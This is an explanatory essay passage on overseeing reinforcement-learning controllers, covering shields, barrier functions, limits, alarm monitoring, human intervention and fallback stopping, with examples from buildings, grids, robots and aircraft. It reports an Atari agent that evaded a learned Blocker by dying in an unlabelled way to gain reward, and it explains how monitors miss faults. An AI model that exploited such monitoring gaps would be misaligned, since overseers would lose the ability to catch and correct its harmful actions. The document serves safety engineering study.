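A shield is a program that checks each proposed action against a safety rule and replaces any that could break it. The idea comes from formal methods, a field that uses mathematical proof to check how computer systems behave. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted it for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017).

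For example, one zone of the building is at 25.4 °C and must not exceed 26 °C. The agent can set the cooling to off, low or high. Over one step, "off" raises the temperature by 0.5 degrees, "low" leaves it unchanged and "high" lowers it by 0.5. Sunshine, people and open doors can shift the result by up to 0.2 degrees either way. (A real room would change more slowly, but these figures keep the arithmetic short.) The shield calculates the highest temperature each action could produce.

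| Proposed action | Expected temperature | Hottest possible temperature | What the shield does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 25.9 °C | 25.4 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 26.1 °C | Blocks it |
| Low | 25.4 °C | 25.4 + 0 + 0.2 = 25.6 °C | Allows it |
| High | 24.9 °C | 25.4 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 25.1 °C | Allows it |

If the agent proposes "off", the shield sends "low" instead because the worst case would exceed the limit, even though the expected result of 25.9 would not. The agent can also submit a ranked list of options, and the shield then sends the first safe one.

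Checking one step ahead is enough only if the zone can never reach a point where every action is unsafe. High cooling ensures this. From any temperature T, it leads to at most T − 0.5 + 0.2, or T − 0.3, so even at exactly 26.0 °C the next temperature is no higher than 25.7 °C. The same holds at every later step, so a safe action is always available, whatever the agent proposes. The shield allows "off" only up to 25.3 °C, "low" only up to 25.8 °C, and "high" at any temperature up to the limit.

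If high cooling took two steps to start working, the zone could warm by 0.7 degrees during each step, so the shield would have to order cooling while the zone was still at 24.6 °C or below.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe a similar case, a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Once the inlet valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds and can let in 2 litres a second, so the tank can gain 6 litres if nobody draws water. To prevent an overflow, their shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

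Their method finds such thresholds automatically by treating control as a game. The designer supplies the safety rule and a rough model of what the surroundings can do, and the surroundings always make the worst move that the model permits. An algorithm finds all the states from which the controller can stay safe forever, and the shield blocks any action that might lead out of those states. The game for the water tank has 602 states. A computer can solve such a game before use, so the running system only has to make quick checks. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that builds the model automatically and computes the shield once, before training. Its demonstrations are small grid worlds, much simpler than a building, where an agent must avoid lava or a pursuer.

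Engineers can place a shield before the agent to give it a list of safe actions, or after the agent to correct any unsafe action it proposes. A shield placed after the agent also works with a policy that is no longer being trained, and engineers don't have to understand or change the network. In either position, the shield intervenes only when an action could lead to a violation, so the agent can still save energy in any safe way.

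An agent trained behind a shield may come to depend on it. When the agent proposes "off" and the shield replaces it with "low", the training algorithm can credit the resulting reward to "off". Training then doesn't discourage the agent from proposing unsafe actions. Penalising these proposals helps, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee they will disappear. The shield therefore has to stay on after training. If an engineer switches it off for maintenance, the building could be left under the control of a policy that never learned to avoid overheating by itself.

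Correcting the agent's actions seems to work better than penalties alone. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that one method that corrected actions reduced temperature violations far more than adjusting the reward did. That method also trained the agent to imitate existing behaviour first, so the correction may not account for all of the improvement.

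### Limits for continuous control

Many controllers can choose any level of cooling, not just one of three. For these, engineers use control barrier functions, which are the continuous counterpart of the shield. A barrier function h measures the distance to the limit, and is positive as long as the system is safely inside it. For the zone, h = 26 − T. The rule limits how quickly this distance may shrink:

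h(next step) ≥ (1 − α) × h(now), with α between 0 and 1

In this example, the cooling power u ranges from 0 to 1, and the temperature changes by 0.5 − u plus the disturbance in one step. Settings of 0, 0.5 and 1 match "off", "low" and "high". At 25.4 °C, h is 0.6. With α at 0.5, h must stay at 0.3 or more, so the next temperature may not exceed 25.7 °C. In the worst case the next temperature is 26.1 − u, so u must be at least 0.4. If the agent proposes no cooling, the program sends 0.4, the smallest correction that satisfies the rule. With α at 1, a setting of 0.1 would be enough, and the zone could reach its limit in one step. A smaller α makes the program intervene earlier and more gently.

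Another approach is to prove that the trained network respects the limit without any correction. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) does this for a simulated home. The method calculates the most the network's output can change for a given change in its input, and uses this to show that temperatures stay within bounds, with a margin of about two degrees. The certified agent had 67% fewer comfort violations than a rule-based controller. The paper's largest energy saving, 27.6%, came from an uncertified agent. A proof like this applies to one set of parameters, so engineers would have to repeat it whenever the policy changed.

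### When the model or the sensor is wrong

The shield's guarantee holds only if its assumptions are correct. Suppose forty people walk into the zone just as the sun comes out, and the disturbance is 0.8 degrees instead of the assumed 0.2. At 25.4 °C, the shield allows low cooling because the assumed disturbance would raise the temperature to at most 25.6 °C, but the zone reaches 26.2 °C. High cooling can't bring the temperature back down, because it removes 0.5 degrees per step while the disturbance adds 0.8, so the zone keeps warming by 0.3 degrees per step.

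The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues has the same restriction in its mathematics. If the surroundings do something that the model rules out, the game counts as won, and the proof does not cover what happens next. The designer of the zone's shield can't solve this by assuming a disturbance of 0.8 from the start, because the available cooling could not then guarantee any limit. But the designer at least learns, before the agent is put into use, that the building would need stronger cooling or a cap on the number of people in the room.

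A faulty sensor can defeat the shield even when the model is right. Suppose the thermometer reads 24.9 °C when the zone is really at 25.9. The shield calculates a worst case of 25.6 for "off" and allows it, but the real temperature could rise to 26.6. If the thermometer sticks at 24.9, the shield will allow "off" at every step, and the zone will warm 0.3 to 0.7 degrees each time. After ten steps it will be three to seven degrees hotter, and the log will show no violations.

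Such faults occur in practice. Luo and colleagues found sensors that had stuck on one value, jumped suddenly, given physically implausible readings or reported in different units from those used in the limits. They also describe a chiller thermometer that read 2 °F higher than the nearby one used for the limit.

A safety margin allows for small measurement errors. If the thermometer may be wrong by 0.3 degrees, the shield can block "off" above a reading of 25.0 instead of 25.3. This gives the agent less freedom to save energy, and on most days the margin will be unnecessary. A margin does little about a stuck sensor. Engineers would need a second thermometer or a check for readings that never change to detect that fault.

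Separate shields for each zone can fail when zones share equipment. Suppose the building's chiller can supply high cooling to only 40 zones at once, and on a hot afternoon all 60 reach 25.9 °C. Low cooling could let any of them reach 26.1 °C, so all 60 shields require high cooling, and 20 zones don't get it, even though each shield was correct for its own zone. A correct shield for the whole building would have to account for all the zones together, and three options in each of 60 zones give 3⁶⁰ combinations, about 4 followed by 28 zeros. Engineers would probably settle for a simpler and more cautious rule, which would also block many harmless combinations.

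### Limits in working cooling systems

Google's data centres are the best-known example of people setting limits on an AI system in advance instead of approving each action. From 2016, an AI system recommended cooling settings, which operators checked and applied. The operators reported that this took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system's successor, which controls the cooling directly.

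Every five minutes, neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The system discards low-confidence actions, then checks the best remaining ones against safety limits that the data-centre operators wrote. It sends its choice to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own limits, so a mistake in one set of limits doesn't automatically reach the equipment.

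Google and DeepMind kept the system within a narrow operating range and accepted lower savings as a result. Compared with the period before AI control, efficiency still improved by 12% at launch and by about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the limits ruled out an action, or how much more a wider range would have saved.

This system may not have used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count it as an example without a public primary source, because it might have used a related method called predictive control. However, Luo and colleagues describe the core of their own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. The safeguards would work the same way with either method.

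Luo and colleagues drew up the 83 limits for their trials with the managers of the two sites and Trane, which supplied the building management system. If each limit had taken two hours to agree on, the whole list would have taken 166 hours, less than the 240 hours it would take to approve one day's settings in the 60-zone building.

At each step, the program generated only candidate actions that respected the limits on commands. Ten neural networks then predicted the effect of each candidate on energy use and on the measured conditions. The program discarded a candidate unless

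average prediction + spread of the ten predictions ≤ limit

Suppose the water must not exceed 45 °F. A candidate with an average prediction of 44.6 and a spread of 0.3 passes, because the sum is 44.9. If the ten networks disagree more and the spread is 0.6, the sum is 45.2, and the program discards the candidate. The agent therefore has to stay further from a limit when its predictions are less certain. To learn, it tried a promising but uncertain action about once in twenty decisions, choosing only among candidates that had passed.

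Some of the limits were wrong at first. On several occasions, limits that made sense individually combined to rule out every candidate action, and the system returned control to the plant's older rule-based controller. In other cases, the limits barred the agent from actions that the older controller took, so the team worked with Trane to relax those limits. A few limits on conditions were so tight that both controllers broke them.

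The agent stayed within the limits on conditions most of the time, about as reliably as the older controller. The researchers don't report how many candidates the limits removed. They also couldn't measure how much the limits increased energy use, because a fair comparison would have required long trials with and without them.

Newer field trials add some evidence, although *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) still describes the use of deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as early-stage. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on existing records rather than by live trial and error. In 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre, the agent saved 14% to 21% of the cooling energy without breaking any safety or operational limit. This is encouraging, though the limits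 may have been generous enough that staying within them did not require careful control.

A limit can hold and still leave people uncomfortable, as a trial in an occupied house in Indiana showed. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) let an agent choose the thermostat setting every hour for a month, with a fixed minimum of 17 °C. The agent used 20.9% less energy than a thermostat that followed the occupants' own settings, but with a wide margin of error (2.6% to 38.3%).

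Part of this saving came from keeping the house colder. When the researchers compared energy use at equal differences between indoor and outdoor temperature, the saving fell to 8%. The rule protected the occupants from dangerous cold, as intended, but they still reported discomfort three times, twice when the house was at 18 °C, one degree above the floor.

The hotel controller from Ali and colleagues has so far run only in shadow mode, in which the system records the agent's proposals but doesn't carry them out. It has done this for 104 cooling units since September 2026. In early observations, the rule limiting each valve movement to 10 percentage points barely took effect. This may mean the agent behaves moderately or the limit is loose, and only real operation will show how often the rule matters.

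A limit can be lax even when machines enforce it strictly, as another of the hotel system's safeguards shows. The system can put an agent in control of a unit if the agent's predicted violation rate is below 40%, and removes the agent automatically only when the measured rate reaches 60%. At that rate, the 60-zone building would have 51,840 violations a day.

### Harms that nobody listed

One objection to all these methods is that people can only write limits against harms they have thought of. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* explains that limits would be sufficient without human oversight only if someone formally described every relevant system and every situation in which the limits must hold. Engineers do this routinely for simple devices such as fuel injector pumps, which also work too fast for a person to oversee. But according to the paper, such controls are impossible to design if the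 context changes or the range of possible actions is open-ended.

Limits for a building are harder to set in advance than limits for a fuel pump, but easier than limits for an open-ended task. The walls and pipes stay where they are, but people change how they use the rooms. A limit of 35 °C might be fine for a storeroom but far too high once someone installs servers there. Luo and colleagues found that a facility manager could easily judge whether a particular situation broke a limit, but that listing all the limits beforehand was very difficult.

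People setting limits in advance need to foresee only the harm, not everything that might cause it. For example, a rule that keeps every room above 18 °C during opening hours, whatever the occupancy sensors report, protects people who sit still in the reading room even if nobody predicted that the sensors would miss them. It also protects them if the cause is a software bug or a badly chosen penalty. The drawback is that the building will sometimes heat empty rooms.

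People can also test limits far more thoroughly than they can test the network. The shield for one zone has three actions and, if it works in tenths of a degree between 20 and 26 °C, 61 temperatures. A computer can check all 183 combinations instantly, and an engineer could read through them in an afternoon. These checks show whether the program enforces the rule correctly, but not whether 26 °C was the right limit or whether the engineers forgot to account for humidity.

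People can revise limits as they learn. Raising the floor in the Indiana house from 17 to 19 °C, for example, would mean changing one number, without retraining the agent. But experience tends to push revisions towards looser limits. Engineers soon have a reason to loosen a limit that is too tight, because the agent runs out of permitted actions or saves less energy, but they have no similar reason to tighten a loose limit or add a missing one until someone suffers harm or complains. Luo and colleagues describe relaxing limits, and Gamble and Gao planned to widen theirs as the technology matured. Neither account mentions adding a limit because the agent had found a harmful action that nobody had ruled out. Such cases may never have occurred, but an owner who waits for them to show up by themselves will learn about them late.

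## Live monitoring and calling in a person

Live monitoring gives people a chance to notice a harm while it is still building up, even if no limit covers it. Nobody can follow 60 settings a minute, so a program watches the agent and calls a person when something looks wrong. The person then has to work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out in time. Monitoring fails if the program misses the problem or the person fails at any of these steps, and a better detector only makes the first failure less likely.

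### What the program can measure

Outcomes are the simplest thing to measure. A program can compare each room's temperature with its comfort range, today's energy use with that of similar days, and the number of complaints with the usual number. But these figures come late, and a stuck thermometer gives the monitor false readings, as it does a shield.

Air traffic controllers guard against faulty readings by comparing several sources. Gaube and colleagues describe how a controller might oversee an AI system that predicts flight paths and conflicts. The controller watches for the system's alerts and for unusual information, such as unexpected weather, and checks both against other sources in the control room, including flight strips (slips that record each flight's details) and alerts from ground staff. A mismatch may reveal an error in the AI system. The building's second thermometer, which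 protects a shield from a stuck sensor, would serve the same purpose.

Other measurements can give a warning before the outcome goes wrong. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) developed two of them in *ThriftyDAgger*, for robots that learn by imitating a person. The first is novelty. The researchers train several networks on different samples of the same records and measure how much their outputs differ. Suppose the outputs of five such networks for zone 17 on an ordinary Tuesday are 20.8, 20.9, 21.0, 21.1 and 21.2 degrees. The variance, which is the average squared distance from their mean, is 0.02. On the morning after a flood has emptied half the building, the outputs are 18, 20, 21, 22 and 24 degrees. The mean is still 21, but the variance is 4, two hundred times as high.

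The second measurement is risk. Another network estimates the robot's chance of completing its task from the current situation, and risk is one minus that estimate. Hoque and colleagues added this measurement because some familiar situations leave little room for error, such as moving a fork close to someone's mouth. For the building, starting the boilers on the coldest morning of the year might be similar.

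Both measurements can miss a mistake that the networks share. All five would treat the reading room full of people sitting still as an empty room, so they would agree on letting it go cold, and the risk estimate would stay low.

A warning signal also has no effect unless engineers build a response to it. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes as flawed the assumption that automated systems will pass unusual cases to a person. A system may register high uncertainty and carry on because nobody built a way for it to hand over to a person.

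### Why a good detector raises 870 alarms a day

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the building's 86,400 daily settings is harmful. A detector flags 99% of the harmful settings and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The day's alarms are then:

real alarms = 8.64 × 0.99 ≈ 8.6

false alarms = 86,391 × 0.01 ≈ 864

The operator gets about 872 alarms a day, or one every 99 seconds, and fewer than nine are real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them would take 73 hours of work a day. The detector is accurate on each setting, but harmless settings outnumber harmful ones so heavily that even a 1% error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,000 harmless settings, instead of the current 1 in 100.

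Designers can get much of that improvement without a better detector by having the program raise one alarm per run of flags, because trouble usually lasts longer than a minute. Suppose the day's nine or so harmful settings all come from one fault in one zone, and false flags come in runs of 20 minutes because a meeting or an open window keeps a room unusual for about that long. The 864 false flags then become 43 alarms, and the real flags become one.

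Grouping also lets engineers raise the detector's threshold, because flagging any one of the nine harmful settings is now enough to reveal the fault. They can raise it until the detector flags, say, half of the harmful settings and 0.1% of the harmless ones. If each setting is flagged independently of the others, the detector misses all nine in only one of every 512 such faults. The false flags fall to 86 a day, in about four runs.

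That looser standard is unsuitable for an operating theatre, where a single bad command matters and the detector would miss it half the time. Engineers could keep the original, more sensitive detector for three critical zones and use the less sensitive threshold in the other 57.

| How the program raises alarms | Alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| One for every flagged setting | 872 | About 1 in 100 |
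| One for each run of flags in a zone | 44 | 1 in 44 |
| One for each run, with the stricter threshold | About 5 | About 1 in 5 |
| One for each run, with the sensitive detector in three critical zones and the stricter threshold elsewhere | About 7 | About 1 in 7 |

An operator could properly investigate seven alarms a day. But the figures depend on the assumptions, the weakest of which is that the detector's misses are independent of each other. A fault that looks normal to the detector at 5:12 will probably also look normal at 5:13, so the real chance of missing all nine settings could be far higher than 1 in 512.

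### Warning a grid operator in time

Power grids have been the main testing ground for alarms from learned agents. In 2021 Marot and colleagues at the French grid operator RTE and several other institutions ran a competition that about 100 people entered. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) explains that an agent had to run a simulated grid and warn an operator when the grid was heading for a blackout. The agent acted every five minutes of a simulated week, while an opponent program disconnected power lines about once a day.

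Each agent had an attention budget of up to three units, which refilled at 1.5 units a day. Each alarm used one unit, so an agent that used all three at once had to wait 16 hours before it could raise another alarm. The building's ungrouped alarms would use more than 500 times this daily allowance.

The timing of alarms mattered as much as their number. The organisers judged that an operator should ideally have 35 minutes to study the problem. They gave no credit for a warning less than ten minutes before a blackout, because it was too late to act on, or more than an hour before, because it was too vague. An agent also had to name which of three regions was threatened, and lost a third of its alarm score if it named the wrong one. Agents were penalised heavily for a blackout without a valid warning.

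The two best agents each avoided a blackout in 16 of the 24 test weeks. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. Some of the valid warnings were partly luck, because the agents ran out of budget at the right moment and would otherwise have kept sending alarms. In one January week, the runner-up sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout, too early to count, and had no budget left for another.

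Marot and colleagues also tested how well simple alarm rules work with different agents. One rule raised an alarm when a line was out and another was overloaded. It gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios for an agent that did nothing, but in only 10 for a skilled agent that used simulation to choose corrective actions. After the researchers changed the rule to account for possible future line failures, the figures rose to 21 and 13. The skilled agent could repair many of the problems that set off alarms, so those alarms wasted the budget. The remaining failures were the hardest to predict, so people may get less warning of failures as agents improve.

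The competition used a formula to represent operators' attention and involved no actual operators, so the results show whether agents could send a timely warning but not whether anyone would have prevented the blackout.

Later work has focused on predicting failures with separate programs. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024) collected about 40,000 data points on the failures of three grid agents, sorted the failures into five groups with distinct causes, and compared five kinds of model for forecasting them. The best one combined many decision trees. The EU project AI4REALNET, which helped fund that study, now covers railways and air traffic too. According to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a report on the project up to September 2025, researchers have improved the failure predictions and built an evaluation scheme with 62 performance indicators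 and 12 scenarios. The scheme includes measures of operators' workload and trust, but the report gives no results from operators.

*AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) presents the software developed from the project. The software connects the learned agents to functions that predict their failures and to a screen that shows the operator the network's state, a timeline of events, risk notifications and suggested actions. The partners planned to integrate the components on a machine at RTE in April 2026.

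In this design, the agent mostly advises. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a dispatcher who monitors the grid at five-minute intervals and tries to spot trouble a few hours ahead. The AI system suggests a remedy, with its predicted effect and a confidence level, and the dispatcher can accept it, ask for an explanation or search for an alternative. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) notes that human air traffic controllers still carry the ultimate responsibility for safety. In Britain, the air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute are developing agents for controllers' work, and *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) sets out a way to test such agents with people involved. The best-developed research on real control rooms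 therefore concerns agents that wait for a person's answer, with much less on agents like the building's controller, which act first and raise an alarm afterwards.

### Rationing requests for help

A robot that can stand still while it waits for help is easier to supervise than a power grid. ThriftyDAgger, from Hoque and colleagues, takes advantage of this. The person chooses how often to help, such as in 1% of time steps. The program then sets its novelty threshold so that 1% of all the situations the robot has met exceed it, and sets its risk threshold in the same way. When novelty or risk exceeds its threshold, the robot hands control to the person.

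The robot takes control back only when its proposed actions closely match the person's and its risk is below the median of past situations. This return threshold is stricter than the one for asking, so control doesn't bounce back and forth. Switching is expensive, as the researchers' formula for the burden on the person shows:

burden = number of switches × (time lost per switch + length of each intervention)

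If each alarm takes a person three minutes to switch attention and five minutes to handle, the building's seven alarms a day would take 56 minutes. The 872 ungrouped alarms would take 116 hours.

Ten people tried ThriftyDAgger with three simulated robots, each of which had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Between requests for help, the participants played a memory card game, which stood in for other work. On average, the three robots completed 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with the next best method of asking for help. The participants also found more pairs of cards, 33.0 compared with 20.9. In a separate condition, they had no card game and watched all three robots continuously, stepping in whenever they saw fit. The robots completed only 5.1 tasks in that condition, even though the participants intervened more often.

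This is good evidence that well-timed requests can work better than constant watching, at least for ten people and a short task. The result applies less well to the building. A 1% budget, which sounds small for a robot, would mean 864 requests a day from the building's controller. To limit requests to ten a day, the manager would have to set the budget at about 0.012%. The threshold is also chosen to produce a certain number of requests, regardless of how many are needed. On a day with no faults, the program would still ask about the most unusual moments, and on a very bad day it might ask so often that it exceeded its budget.

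Rooms also keep cooling while a request waits. The robots in the experiment waited idle for help for an average of about 26 of 350 time steps, but the delay did not harm the ring.

### Training a program to step in

If a person cannot watch for long, a program might learn to intervene from a short period of human monitoring. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Trial without Error* with deep reinforcement learning agents in three Atari games. They chose one event in each game to treat as a catastrophe: in Pong, the agent moving its paddle too close to the bottom of the screen; in Space Invaders, shooting its own defensive barriers; and in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level.

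For about four and a half hours, one researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher blocked the action, sent a safe one instead and gave the agent a penalty. The researchers then trained a second network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. They set its threshold low, accepting some needless blocks to miss as few catastrophes as possible. The Blocker took over for the next 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

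Agents with oversight learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well without causing a catastrophe, while agents without it caused more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong Blocker also stopped an agent that the researchers had trained to seek out catastrophes.

Penalizing catastrophic actions without blocking them worked less well. Agents that received large penalties caused far fewer catastrophes but never stopped entirely. In Pong, this was because the network kept changing and periodically lost what it had learned. Long after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action still swung between one in a billion and three in ten.

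In Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats the easy first level. The first Blocker prevented this for 16 million frames. Then the agent found that it could die by moving along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting for the Coyote, the character that chases it. The training examples contained nothing similar, and the Blocker did not stop it. Deaths rose almost to the rate of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the training examples and retrained the Blocker, which cut deaths to 0.0001 per frame, one-fiftieth of the rate without oversight.

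An agent that learns by trial and error will, in effect, search for gaps in its monitoring if getting through them earns enough reward. Freezing the policy ends this search, but a Blocker for a building would also have to handle unlabelled situations, such as a new tenant or a rebuilt floor.

The labour cost was the other obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimated it as:

human time = time per judgement × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

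In Pong, a person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation and saw one catastrophe per 166 observations, so collecting 120 catastrophes took about 4.4 hours. This was quick because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes so often. A competent agent attempts only about one in 100,000 frames, so teaching the Blocker one very simple rule would take 110 days of nonstop watching. For the building, with ten seconds per setting and one harmful setting in 10,000, collecting 120 examples would take 3,333 hours. That is two weeks for the team of ten reviewers that approval would need permanently, so a large owner might be able to afford it. The money would be badly spent if the reviewers missed most of the harmful settings, because the Blocker would learn to miss them too.

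Robotics researchers have kept the idea but reduced the person's share of the work. Most of the methods that followed still relied on an operator to monitor the robot, choose when to intervene and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* (2026) moves these tasks, and the decision to hand control back, to an intervention agent that learns alongside the robot's policy. The person remains only as an outer safety backstop. This saves a great deal of labour, but the person now has two learned systems to understand and gets less practice at intervening than operators did with the earlier methods.

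### What the person needs to notice, understand and change

How long a person has to step in depends on how fast harm builds up rather than how fast the agent acts. Suppose a fault makes a room cool by 0.1 °C a minute, and the room must not fall below 12 °C. If the operator needs 35 minutes to respond, as in the grid competition, and the heating takes another 15 minutes to work, the room will cool by 5 °C. The alarm therefore has to sound at 17 °C or above. In a server room that warms by 1 °C a minute, the temperature would rise by 50 °C over the same delay, so engineers would have to rely on an automatic limit.

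The 35 minutes allow time to study the problem properly. Taking the controls is much quicker. Drivers of partly automated cars usually do it within seconds of a warning, but they need longer to understand the traffic around them. Someone who has been away from a process for hours has lost situation awareness, the knowledge of what is happening and where it is heading. Marot and colleagues describe how operators who rely on a dependable system can lose track of what it is doing, so that when they have to step in, they don't know what the problem is or where it lies.

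Reliable systems are also boring to watch. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the example of a fleet of autonomous vehicles so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders while supervising it. They argue that an overseer must be able to stay attentive, so a job that makes this impossible does not provide effective oversight, however good the person is. They also point out the irony that companies often introduce AI because people make mistakes, then put the same people in charge of catching the AI's mistakes.

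A screen with no alarms can mislead even an attentive operator. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. They were looking at one image at a time, which is far easier than following 60 zones. For the building's operator, the absence of an alarm works like a suggestion that all is well, and that suggestion will nearly always be right.

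Researchers are trying to support operators' attention as well as measure its limits. *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (2026) uses reinforcement learning and simulated eye movements to personalise what a display highlights. Amazu, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, examine whether data on operators' behaviour can predict a correct response to an alarm. If so, the data might show that an operator is struggling before they make a mistake. A simpler measure would be to plant a few test faults each month and count how many the operators find. This would give the owner a detection rate for the staff who actually work the night shift, and would keep the work from becoming completely uneventful.

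An operator who understands a problem also needs a way to act on it. If the operator corrects one setting in zone 17, the agent replaces it within a minute. Such a correction comes close to the "pseudo-options" that Sterz and colleagues warn against, controls that seem to influence a system but make no real difference. A useful control has to last longer than the agent's decision cycle. The operator might lock the zone at 20 degrees for two hours, narrow its permitted range, or take over control of the whole building.

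Operators also need to feel free to use the controls they have. The EDPS observes that people may hesitate to override a system for fear of the consequences if the system was right. A night operator who switches off the preheating and leaves 400 office workers cold in the morning will probably hesitate next time. The building's owner can help more than any engineer by deciding beforehand that a mistaken but reasonable intervention will not count against the operator.

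### Pilots aboard learned fighter aircraft

People have far less time to intervene with a fighter aircraft than with a building. In flights between December 2022 and September 2023, learned agents controlled the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. At that speed, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds.

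Safety pilots sat in the cockpit with an independent way to disengage the AI. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that two pilots monitored the systems, switched between different agents, and never had to take over the flying. The test team started with defensive manoeuvres, built up gradually to the hardest ones, and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights.

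The flights show that trained pilots could supervise the agents under test conditions without a mishap. No pilot had to take over, so we don't know how well they would have rescued the aircraft. The number of flights is also small. Even if the agents had needed a takeover once every eight flights on average, there would have been a 6% chance of seeing none in 21.

Similar tests have followed on other aircraft. In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab let Centaur, an agent from the defence company Helsing, fly a Gripen E fighter on three test flights over the Baltic Sea. According to GovCon Exec's *Saab Tests Helsing’s AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*, Helsing says it trains Centaur by reinforcement learning. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* reports that a safety pilot aboard could take control and that the agent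 issued commands to fire. Breaking Defense describes these commands as cues for the pilot to fire, which would mean that a person still made the most serious decision while the agent made all the fast ones.

D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that AI agents aboard the X-62A carried out 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights in April 2026. The US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force have since moved on to ordinary F-16s that they converted for AI control. The pilot can flip a switch to change between human and AI control (DARPA, 2026).

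These pilots work under much better conditions than most people who oversee a fast agent. They watch one aircraft for the length of a flight, know that the agent is experimental, and feel every turn. They are experts at the agent's task. The building's operator, by contrast, watches 60 zones over an eight-hour shift, using a system that has worked for months.

Military planners don't intend to keep those conditions either. DARPA wants pilots eventually to command teams of uncrewed aircraft, and its earlier programme aimed to let the AI handle the dogfight while the pilot concentrated on the wider battle. In that programme, researchers put sensors in the cockpits of L-29 training jets to measure pilots' physical responses, which I-Connect007's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes as clues to whether a pilot trusts the AI. A pilot who trusts the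 AI can look elsewhere, but would then need time to catch up before taking over, and in a dogfight there may be about a second.

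## Stopping the agent and reaching a safe state

When a safety pilot disengages the AI in a fighter aircraft, the aircraft still needs someone to fly it. A power grid has to balance supply and demand at every moment, and an operating theatre needs fresh air until the operation is over. The 60-zone building also needs control on a freezing night. If switching off the agent shuts the heating valves, the pipes may burst by morning.

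A stop therefore has to lead to a safe state, a condition in which the process can remain without causing harm. A small ground robot reaches one by braking to a standstill, but an aircraft in flight has to land first. The building can go without heating for an hour but not overnight, because a room at 21 °C that loses 0.1 °C a minute reaches 12 °C in 90 minutes.

### From trigger to restart

Stopping an agent safely requires something to trigger the stop, a fallback controller to take over and bring conditions back to normal, and someone to decide whether the agent may resume. Luo and colleagues built all of this into their chiller plants. Each plant's older rule-based controller ran everything by default, and the agent's recommendations took effect only after an operator flipped a switch.

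The older controller took over automatically if the agent broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, or if it produced no action because of a bug or conflicting limits. The research team or Trane could also disable the agent by hand whenever its recommendations made them uncomfortable. After a manual stop, the agent stayed off until Trane re-enabled it.

The older controller, which served as the fallback, was also in regular use. For part of the trials, the researchers alternated daily between it and the agent to compare energy use fairly, which gave them recent evidence that it worked. A fallback that has been idle for two years offers much less assurance, because someone may have replaced a pump or rebuilt a floor since then.

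Even a working fallback can cause trouble when it takes over. Suppose the agent has let all 60 zones cool to 19 °C because electricity gets cheaper at ten o'clock. If ordinary thermostats take over at half past nine, they may all turn the heat to full at once and overload the building's supply. Engineers could avoid this by starting the thermostats ten zones at a time.

### The Simplex arrangement

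A fallback controller can bring the process to a safe state only if it takes over early enough. The Simplex arrangement, which engineers originally devised for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems, defines exactly how early that must be. It combines an untrusted, high-performance controller (here, the agent), a trusted fallback controller, and a monitor that selects which controller acts.

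Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, explain the idea with a ground robot whose fallback controller simply brakes as hard as it can. The robot's stopping distance is:

braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × maximum deceleration)

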